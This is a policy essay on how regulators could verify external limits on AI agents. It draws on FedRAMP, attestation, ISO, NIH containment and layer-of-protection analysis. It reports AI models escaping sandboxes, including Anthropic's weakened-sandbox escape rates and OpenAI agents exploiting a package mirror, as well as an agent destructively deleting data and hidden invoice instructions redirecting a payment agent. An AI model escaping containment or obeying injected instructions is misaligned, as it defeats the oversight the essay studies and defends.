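Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that by early November 2026, the new process had produced seven full Class A certificates and one full Class C certificate, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. Another 12 services had Class B certificates from the pilot phase, and roughly 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had pilot Class C certificates. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. The first Class A certificate came over 17 months after FedRAMP announced the reform.

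These figures measure output. The case for frequent checking still rests on arithmetic, because nobody has yet published evidence that services certified under 20x have fewer breaches or shorter-lived faults. It is too early to expect such evidence, since the new detection rules don't become mandatory until 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027.

### How long a fault stays hidden

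If a limit fails at a random moment between two checks T days apart, and the next check is certain to find the fault, the fault goes undetected for T/2 days on average and T days at most. The average is six months with yearly audits and twelve hours with daily checks.

A regulator also needs to know how many deployments are faulty at any moment. If each deployment develops λ faults a year at random, and T is now in years, the share with at least one undetected fault is

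1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

The table assumes one fault a year in each of 1,000 deployments and immediate repair after detection.

| Time between checks | Average time hidden | Faulty deployments at any moment | Where FedRAMP uses this interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 368 | Independent assessment of every indicator |
| 3 months | 46 days | 115 | Anything that isn't a machine, such as a procedure |
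| 1 month | 15 days | 41 | Machines under Rev5 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10 | Machines in 20x Class B |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 4 | Machines in 20x Class C |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 | Recommended for samples of similar machines in Class D |

Real checks miss some faults. If each check finds a fault with probability p, independently of the others, the fault stays hidden for T(1/p − ½) on average, where T is the time between checks. A yearly audit that catches 90% of faults leaves them hidden for an average of 223 days, while a daily check that catches only half leaves them hidden for a day and a half, so checking more often can make up for a much lower detection rate.

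Checking more often doesn't help when an automated check can't detect a particular fault, because the check usually makes the same mistake every day. If the program tests connections by name and never by numerical address, it will never detect a fault that affects only numerical addresses, even if it runs hourly. This is the best reason to keep a yearly audit alongside daily checks, as long as the auditor examines the checking program as well as the settings. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, a set of rules from the pilot phase, required assessors to examine both.

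Frequent checks also make it harder for a firm to loosen a limit briefly and restore it without being caught. If the firm opens its firewall for one week a year, an auditor who visits on a random day has about a 2% chance of catching it, and no chance if the firm knows the date of the visit and picks a different week. A daily check would certainly detect it. But if the firm opens the firewall for only an hour, a check at a random time each day has about a 4% chance of detecting it. The firm should therefore also record every change to a limit as it happens, in a log that its administrators can't edit.

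None of this stops an accident in progress. Even an hourly check would almost certainly have come too late to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Comparing settings would not have caught the OpenAI agents that got back online through an unknown flaw. Narrow credentials and the network alarm have to cover those cases.

Repairs take time too. For the most serious flaws that attackers can reach from the internet and are likely to exploit, FedRAMP recommends that Class C providers reduce the danger within two days of evaluating the flaw, and Class D providers within twelve hours. For Class C, adding two days to the average of one and a half gives three and a half days of exposure, plus the time the evaluation takes. FedRAMP has to allow for services that whole agencies depend on, but an AI law can be stricter with the supplier agent, because the firm can stop the agent as soon as a check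 fails and have a clerk pay the invoices.

### Which changes to report

A duty to report changes covers the time between checks, but an AI regulator would need to alter FedRAMP's version before using it. *Significant Change Notification* (FedRAMP, 2026) sorts changes by how much they disrupt the service.

| FedRAMP's category | Example | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Updating firewall rules; issuing new access tokens | None |
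| Adaptive | Adding a model to an AI service that already has approval, without exposing customer data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects government data in a new way | 30 and 10 business days before, then after completion and after testing |
| Change of class | Moving from Class B to Class C | New certificate |

The first row makes sense for a cloud company that adjusts its firewalls every day. But the supplier agent's bound is the firewall rule itself, and a routine update could remove it. The second row has a similar problem, because under FedRAMP's rule the agencies might not hear about a new model for two weeks, whereas a paired certificate would have lapsed before the model ran.

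An AI regulator could keep the form of FedRAMP's change notices but redefine the categories, so that the amount of notice depends on whether a change widens what the agent can reach. Each FedRAMP notice gives the reason for the change, an analysis of its effects, a timetable for testing it, and the name and title of whoever approved it. The provider keeps a year of notices in a machine-readable format. In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and file the notice later, and an AI deployer would need the same option when closing a hole in its firewall.

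Where FedRAMP requires notice of a change, it doesn't normally require advance approval, though it can when the provider is under a corrective action plan. An AI law would need to make advance approval the default for changes that loosen a limit.

### How attestation works

So far, the regulator has to trust whatever reads the settings. Attestation replaces some of that trust with signed evidence from the hardware, in six steps.

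1. The firm and the regulator agree on reference values, which are hashes of the approved software, configuration files and, where the firm has them, the model's weights.
2. When the machine starts, a small program built into the hardware calculates the hash of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it. The hardware combines each hash with the earlier ones in a protected register.
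3. The verifier, which could be the regulator's own server, sends the machine a random number.
4. The secure hardware signs a report containing the register's value and the random number. It uses a private key that is specific to the chip and never leaves it.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that its own random number is in the report, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
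6. If everything matches, the credential service issues the agent's token. If not, the agent gets no token and can't pay anyone.

The second step works because software can add to the register but can't overwrite it. Each new value is

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing one component, or the order in which they load, changes every later value. The random number stops the firm from replaying a report it saved on a day when the configuration was correct.

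The sixth step makes the agent's access depend on the attestation evidence. For example, if the agent's tokens last fifteen minutes and the machine must attest before each renewal, the agent gets no new tokens after the machine restarts with an altered firewall rule.

A valid attestation report proves that specific code and a specific configuration started on a specific machine, but not that the configuration is adequate. If the approved firewall rule lets the agent reach any address on the internet, the report will still be valid. The report also can't show that no other copy of the model is running elsewhere, because it covers only the machine that produced it. Research in 2025 weakened some of the hardware guarantees, particularly against people with physical access to the machine.

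A measurement at start-up can also become outdated. If someone changes a setting while the machine is running, the register keeps its old value unless the software measures the setting again. To prevent this, the firm can make the configuration read-only, so that every change needs a restart and a new measurement. Limits enforced on other machines need their own evidence. A separate gateway can attest in the same way, but the payment cap is in the bank's systems, so the regulator would have to ask the bank for evidence of it.

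The deployer may also cheat. Ansari's list of threats from deployers includes subverting attestation and lying about which model is running. A dishonest firm could keep one approved machine for the regulator to check and do its real work on another. To help prevent that, the approved machine can create an encryption key when it starts and include the public half in its signed report. If the bank accepts payment requests only from the holder of the private half, the second machine can't make payments, though it could still do anything that doesn't involve the bank.

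### Who should do the checking

The deployer can check most often, and it knows which settings matter. It also loses money whenever a failed check stops the agent, so it has a reason to design checks that are easy to pass. Its checks are a good source of daily data but a poor basis for a certificate unless somebody else tests them.

The cloud provider can read the live firewall rules and quotas without asking the deployer. Ansari cites work by Heim and colleagues, who argue that compute providers could act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for advanced AI. But a provider earns more when a customer raises a quota, and it risks losing a customer it reports. Google and Amazon also develop their own models, so they would sometimes be judging competitors or themselves. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs,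 but a provider can check settings such as firewall rules without reading anyone's prompts.

A paid auditor has the skills and works for neither the deployer nor the cloud provider, but one of them pays for the audit. For that reason, ProPublica says in a follow-up to its investigation that the independence of FedRAMP's assessors has "an asterisk."

Its main example is Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, a set of services for sensitive government data. In 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. Microsoft's answers were incomplete, and the review lasted almost five years. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. Both still recommended the product. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings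 because it knew that assessors might not criticise a client in an official report. Kratos told ProPublica that it stands by its assessment. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and its main contact with the programme said the problem was the lack of a standard for the diagrams.

The state takes no fee from the deployer, but it did little better in the same case. By late 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". They authorised it anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because much of the government was already using it. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if it let deployments run while it reviewed them, so a bounded-operation law should keep the requirement that approval come before deployment.

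The other weakness is money. FedRAMP's annual budget of $10 million is its lowest in a decade. It now has about two dozen employees, too few to inspect thousands of services in any depth, whatever the rules require. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says the programme now has stronger oversight.

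A regulator could inspect a random sample of deployments. If a company has 200 deployments and ten of them have a loosened limit, a regulator that tests 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The company can't know which 20 to prepare. FedRAMP also lets providers use representative samples, but a regulator should choose the sample itself.

A sensible division would have the deployer run the daily checks, the cloud provider and the bank confirm the settings they hold, and an auditor test the checking process once a year. The regulator would choose the auditor and pay it from a fee charged to every applicant, so that the auditor couldn't lose a client by writing a harsh report. The auditor should also send its findings directly to the regulator. FedRAMP currently has assessors give their summary, including any failures and disputes, to the provider, which puts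 it in the package. The provider may change the presentation but not the meaning, a rule that is difficult to enforce if nobody else has the original.

### The White House accord and California's law

AI companies in the United States are about to begin voluntary outside audits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials from the administration's AI task force have since met the six companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).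 The minimum control standards are due by 31 January 2027.

With those dates, the auditors will have a client but no common standard to audit against for up to a month, and companies that choose their auditors first may influence what the standards require. The audits' usefulness for a bounded-operation requirement will also depend on the content of the standards. An auditor who has to attempt forbidden connections can find a misconfigured limit that reading policies wouldn't reveal. The accord covers six large companies, so it wouldn't apply to the firm with the supplier agent.

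Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, sees a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would presumably gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is still fair. FedRAMP addresses it by accepting only assessors it has recognised and listing them publicly, and an AI regulator could do the same.

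California has a law rather than an accord, but is still working out how to check compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer is Scott Singer, examines how to carry out Senate Bill 53. The law requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and gives public bodies powers to verify what the companies report. California has yet to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The study also concludes that the state needs stronger organisations to evaluate AI systems. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, a sign of how small the pool of experts is.

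The level of detail required in a company's framework will largely determine whether anyone can verify an external limit under the Californian law. An assessor has little to test if the company promises that it "isolates high-risk evaluations". If the company instead promises that a named gateway blocks every destination except two, that a program tests this daily, and that a failed test stops the evaluation, an assessor can check each part in an afternoon. Since a company faces a penalty for departing from its framework, it has a reason to prefer the vague version unless California requires the precise one.

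## Deciding whether external limits are enough

An assessor can confirm that every limit in a deployment works without knowing whether the limits are enough. Regulators of factory machines, medical devices, biology laboratories and chemical plants have faced the same problem, and their rules show when a safeguard outside the hazard should count as reducing risk.

### How safety standards rank safeguards

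ISO 12100 is the basic international standard for designing safe machines. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, has designers reduce risk in three steps. First, they change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, for example by limiting the force of a moving part until it can't injure anyone. If that isn't practicable or doesn't reduce the risk enough, they add safeguards such as a locked cover. Last, they warn users about the remaining risk, but warnings can't replace either of the earlier steps.

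The draft explains that a machine's inherent features are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated, and people may ignore instructions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) gave this reason in almost the same words.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same order. According to *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an article from Britain's standards body, BSI, the manufacturer must verify that each measure is in place and that it works. If the risk is still unacceptable and the benefits don't outweigh it, the manufacturer has to modify the device, restrict its use or abandon it. The EU's medical device law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), legally requires manufacturers to follow this order.

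This ranking seems to put external limits on AI second. An intrinsic bound resembles safe design, a firewall resembles a guard, and an instruction in the prompt resembles a warning label. But the comparison depends on what counts as the machine. If the machine is the whole deployment, a firm that never connects a tool for deleting records has removed the hazard of deletion by design. If the firm connects the tool but blocks it with a permission setting, it has only added a guard, which an administrator could remove.

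The ranking also allows guards. A press that shapes steel has to be strong enough to crush a hand, so its designer can't remove the hazard without making the press useless. The designer of a model that looks for security flaws has the same problem.

Two other parts of the ISO draft apply to AI deployments. Measures the designer builds in are preferable to those left to the user, and usually work better. Designers must also consider whether people have a reason to defeat a safeguard, for instance because it slows their work. Staff will soon look for a way around an approval gate that delays every payment by a day, even if the gate looks strict in a filing.

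The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes close to a bounded-operation requirement for robots. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The provision leaves open whether that limit must come from the machine's learned behaviour or from a separate controller. The regulation also requires that guards not be easy to bypass and that machines collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration.

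### Combining physical and biological containment

The genetic engineering guidelines from the NIH (2024), the US government's medical research agency, are a closer parallel to the choice between external limits and intrinsic bounds. They set four levels of physical containment, BL1 to BL4, which use measures such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. They also cover biological containment, which weakens the organism so that it can't survive or pass on its engineered DNA outside the laboratory. For bacteria, biological containment has a moderate level, HV1, and a high level, HV2.

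The guidelines call these methods complementary and let laboratories exchange some of one for some of the other.

| Standard combination | Permitted alternative |
|---|---|
| BL3 equipment with HV1 organisms | BL2 equipment with HV2 organisms |
| BL3 equipment with HV2 organisms | BL4 equipment with HV1 organisms |
| BL4 equipment with HV1 organisms | BL3 equipment with HV2 organisms |

Each exchange changes the equipment by only one level and leaves the building and working practices the same. A laboratory that uses a weaker organism can therefore reduce physical containment somewhat, but it still needs it.

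How far containment can be relaxed depends on what the researcher can prove. A researcher who wants to put DNA from one of the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola, into harmless bacteria may work at BL2 if they demonstrate that the bacteria contain only a "totally and irreversibly defective" part of the virus's genome. Otherwise, the work must take place at BL4. The guidelines also allow researchers to modify the dangerous viruses themselves at BL4, which sets a precedent for relying on external containment when the organism has no intrinsic bound, provided that the containment is the strictest available.

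NIH certifies an organism as HV2 only if test data show that the new DNA escapes less than once in 100 million cases under specified conditions. Modified versions need their own certificates. If NIH withdraws a certificate, researchers generally have to move the DNA to another organism or use stricter physical containment. An AI regulator could similarly respond to unfavorable findings about a model by requiring stronger external limits.

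AI developers can't match that standard of proof. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 100 million, a tester needs about 300 million trials without an escape. Less than a millilitre of dense bacterial culture contains that many cells. If all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review had been clean, they would have shown, at the same confidence level, only that the rate was below about one in 47,000. Unlike bacteria, an AI system may also look for flaws in its containment.

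### Counting independent layers

Chemical engineers have a method for deciding whether a set of safeguards is enough, called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers published a book on it in 2001. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a stuck valve that leads to an explosion. According to AIChE's *LOPA*, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it meets three conditions:

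- it prevents the consequence when it works as designed
- it doesn't depend on the event that starts the accident or on any part of another layer
- somebody can audit it

Primatech, a process safety consultancy, warns that a safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another, and that mistakes are common. The audit condition often gets no attention until somebody has to carry out the audit, according to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, a 2014 conference talk.

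The estimated frequency of harm is the frequency of the starting event multiplied by each layer's probability of failure:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The analyst compares the result with a target frequency, as the British government's Health and Safety Laboratory explains in slides from HSL (2016).

Suppose hidden instructions in invoices lead the supplier agent to try to send suppliers' bank details to a stranger. Three layers can stop it: the agent's database token doesn't let it read the details, the proxy blocks unknown addresses, and an alarm at the gateway cuts the connection. If these layers fail independently with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000.

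A failure rate of 0.05 is plausible for a real limit. A setting that develops one fault a year and is checked monthly is faulty about 4% of the time, by the formula in the previous section.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several layers which would otherwise be independent. For example, one administrator may manage all three of the agent's layers and load the wrong configuration file. If there is a 1% chance that such an error has disabled all three, the share becomes

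0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00025 ≈ 0.01025,

which is about 41 times worse. It doesn't take much carelessness to reach 1%, since one mistake a year that lasts less than four days is enough.

| Arrangement | Share of attempts that succeed | Average time between leaks, with 20 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.00025 | 200 years |
| One administrator's error can disable all three | 0.01025 | 5 years |
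| The same, with a fourth layer (p = 0.1) under that administrator | 0.01002 | 5 years |
| Three layers, with the alarm under a different administrator | 0.00125 | 40 years |

Adding a fourth layer under the same administrator barely reduces leaks, while putting the alarm under someone else's control makes them eight times rarer. Even then, the proxy and the alarm aren't fully independent if they read the same list of permitted addresses, because one wrong entry would defeat both. A regulator should therefore ask who can change each limit and what data it relies on before asking how many limits there are.

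British regulators have seen how difficult it is in practice to decide whether safeguards are enough. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. According to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, a task group from industry and government later suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to decide how reliable such protection must be. But the reviewers found that the depots' analyses inconsistently handled dependencies between the events that could start an overflow and the layers of protection against it.

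Under the independence condition, an AI model's trained refusal, though a popular safeguard, can't count as a layer against the model's own misbehaviour, because both come from the same weights. Good training still makes the starting event rarer, so it belongs in f₀.

LOPA also assumes that a layer's failure rate stays the same however often the layer is tested. That assumption suits a valve holding back a chemical, but a capable agent can learn from each refusal and try something else. A regulator should therefore put less trust in the product of small probabilities when the model is more skilled.

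### A procedure for judging a system

A regulator could combine these rules in seven steps.

1. Read the law. If it bounds what the model is able to do, external limits can't satisfy it, and the assessment has to concentrate on the model.
2. List the possible harms, starting with the worst, and the event that would set off each one.
3. Remove whatever the task doesn't need, including tools, data, credentials and surplus ability in the model.
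4. For each harm, count only the external limits that would prevent it by themselves, share no cause with the starting event or each other, and allow an outsider to test them.
5. Multiply the failure probabilities, add the common causes, and compare the result with the maximum the regulator has set.
6. Suppose that every external limit fails at once. If the victims could recover from the harm, external limits may be enough. If they couldn't, require an intrinsic bound against that harm or the strictest containment available.
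7. Write down what would void the approval.

The sixth step is necessary because the probabilities are rough estimates. If an estimate is 40 times too low, a firm that expected to lose £100 a year loses £4,000. The same error in estimating the risk of a break-in at a hospital could lead to deaths. It also matters who bears the loss, because a firm can choose to risk its own money, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

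### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a forged invoice leads the supplier agent to try to pay an account that isn't on its list of suppliers.

| Limit | Does it count against this harm? |
|---|---|
| The bank refuses accounts that aren't on the list | Yes |
| The bank caps payments at £10,000 a month | It limits the loss but doesn't prevent the payment |
| Tokens expire after fifteen minutes | No, because a payment takes seconds |
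| The compute quota | No, because one request is enough |
| A prompt that tells the agent to watch for fraud | No, it is only a warning |
| A clerk who checks the accounts each month | No, though the clerk may help to recover the money |

If this happens ten times a year and the bank's check fails once in 1,000 attempts, the firm will make an average of one such payment a century. The loss can't exceed £10,000 if the cap holds, so the average loss is at most £100 a year. The regulator shouldn't multiply the failure rates of the cap and the list, since one fault in the bank's systems could disable both.

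A false invoice from a supplier on the list is more likely to succeed, because the bank will accept the payment. The cap still limits the loss, and the firm knows whom to ask for its money back. The firm can reduce such errors by testing the agent's accuracy, but it doesn't need proof of what the model can do.

The model's abilities matter more if the agent escapes from its sandbox, because the bank's limits don't protect other companies' systems. The third step helps here. Paying invoices doesn't require a leading model, so the firm can use a weaker one that does badly on hacking tests. Testers can then attack the sandbox with a stronger model. If that model can't get out after a long attempt, the regulator has good evidence, though not proof, that the weaker one won't. ISO's draft has designers allow a similar margin when safety depends on a rope or chain.

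The regulator should approve this agent on the basis of its external limits, and the only intrinsic condition should be that the firm uses a weak model. The approval lapses if the firm makes any change that its change control plan forbids, such as replacing the model. It should also lapse if the firm moves the payment cap from the bank into its own software. The cap would still be £10,000, but the firm's administrator could then disable it along with the agent's other limits.

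The best objection is that nobody knows everything a general model can do, so the firm is connecting an unknown system to a bank account. That is true, but the bank's limits don't depend on what the model knows, and the agent would have to break into the bank's systems to change them. If a cheap, widely available model could do that, any criminal could use it from anywhere, and refusing this firm's application wouldn't protect the bank.

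### A model with strong hacking ability in a company's cloud

Suppose a software company runs a leading model in its own cloud account to look for flaws in its products. In the worst case, the model escapes and breaks into other organisations' systems. If every external limit failed, the victims would be people outside the company, and some of the damage might be permanent. The system therefore needs either an intrinsic bound or the strictest containment.

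The model can't have an intrinsic bound on hacking, because hacking is its job. The company can show only that the model rarely exceeds its permitted scope. The table estimates how much that contributes. It treats Anthropic's weakened-sandbox rates for Claude Mythos 5 (39%) and Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) as the chance that a run includes one escape attempt, and it uses the layer probabilities from the bank details example.

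| Expected escapes in 1,000 runs | At the 39% rate | At the 3.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| One administrator's error can disable all three | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| One layer under a different administrator | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Better training makes escapes about 12 times rarer in every row, so it is well worth requiring. But the better-trained model with one careless administrator is more dangerous than the worse-trained model behind three independent layers. The true figures could be higher, because a model that is good at finding flaws may defeat several layers with the same skill. Two firewalls that run the same software could have the same flaw, so the second might add little protection.

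The company also lacks the testing margin that the supplier agent has, because there is no stronger public model that testers could use to attack the sandbox first. They can give the same model ten times its normal quota, which is a useful test but provides a smaller margin.

The regulator should follow the NIH's example and approve this system only under the strictest containment. The machine should have no route to any server with an outside connection. It should hold copies of the company's source code but no working keys. The cloud provider, rather than the company, should run the alarm. These protections are separate because the first removes the route out, the second removes keys the model could use, and the third has a different administrator. The regulator should give no credit for a second firewall under the company's control or for assurances in the model's output that it will stay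 in scope.

People also have to carry the results out. If the model writes a fix, it could put a new flaw into software that thousands of customers will run. So the company should accept only a short, fixed-format report giving the file, line and problem, and have its own engineers write the fix. This makes the model less useful, but finding the flaw is often the hard part.

The approval should end if anyone adds a connection, even through another server, or if one person gains control of both the isolation and the alarm. It should also end if the company changes the model or can't explain an alarm. The regulator should suspend the approval if the same model escapes from a similar environment elsewhere, as NIH can withdraw the certificate for an organism that many laboratories use.

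OpenAI also described its environment as highly isolated, so a critic could fairly ask why anyone should trust this one. The main difference is that this machine can't reach anything like the package mirror that OpenAI's agents exploited. Some risk remains from flaws in the cloud platform and from employees who connect something they shouldn't. If the regulator considers even that risk too high, the consistent decision is to refuse, because more firewalls wouldn't reduce it much.

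The company may object that attackers will use connected models while its own has to work offline. An offline model can't test live systems, and engineers have to update its files by hand. But most of the defensive value comes from reading source code, which needs no connection. The company can test its live systems with a weaker model whose sandbox has withstood an attack by a stronger one.

### A model with published weights

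Suppose a developer wants approval to publish the weights of a general model with strong hacking ability. No external limit counts toward this decision. The developer can recommend a sandbox, but under ISO's ranking the recommendation is only information for the user.

A more precise reason comes from LOPA, which requires a layer to be independent of the event that starts the accident. Here the same person controls both. Suppose 100,000 people download the model and ten of them intend to attack somebody. Even if the other 99,990 run it in a perfect sandbox, and a survey shows that 99.99% of users keep the limits, the limits would be missing in the ten cases where they matter.

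The intrinsic bound therefore has to survive an attempt to remove it. The NIH's phrase "totally and irreversibly defective" describes this standard well. A trained refusal fails it because a little more training can undo the refusal. Kimi K3.1 Pro would also fail, since it still solved 81% of the hacking tasks after Moonshot filtered its later training data.

The filtered biology models that O'Brien and colleagues trained come much closer for the knowledge they lack, but the retraining attack they withstood would cost only about $85. If the regulator is worried about a group with $100,000, it needs to test the models against an attack roughly 1,200 times as large. It should also give the retrained model search tools and relevant documents, because an attacker would do the same.

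The regulator should refuse to approve publication of this model. It could approve a weaker model if even determined retraining and good tools didn't make it dangerous. It could also approve a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download, since withholding it would prevent little harm. Someone who downloads an approved model to pay invoices would still need approval for that deployment, where the external limits would count as they do for the supplier agent.

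Voiding the approval later would achieve little. The developer could remove the file from its website, but thousands of copies would remain. The regulator therefore has to treat this decision as permanent.

The strongest objection is that nobody can demonstrate such a bound for a capable general model, so demanding one amounts to refusal. That is true of publication, and a legislature that adopts this rule should say so instead of presenting it as a technical test that developers might pass. But the developer may still host the model, where external limits do count, so the rule is much less restrictive than a ban on the model.

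Safety law has precedents on both sides. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that can't make a device's risk acceptable, or show that its benefits outweigh that risk, must restrict its use or abandon the device, even if nobody knows how to build a safer one. The EU's Machinery Regulation is less strict. According to EUR-Lex, if the state of the art makes a safety objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must design the machine to come as close to it as possible. A supporter of open models could ask for the same allowance, which would let a developer publish a model after using the best filtering and training available.

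That allowance suits machines because each one can injure only the people near it, and its maker can recall it. It could also suit hosted models, since their developers can correct or withdraw them. Published weights spread without limit and nobody can recall them, so the stricter precedent fits them better when they could cause severe harm.

Refusal would still harm small firms, which would lose a cheap model they could run privately, and researchers, who would lose the chance to study its weights. It would also give the few companies that can afford to host large models power over everyone else. If a similar model appears abroad six months later and software makers haven't used the delay to repair flaws, the regulator will have caused this harm for very little benefit.
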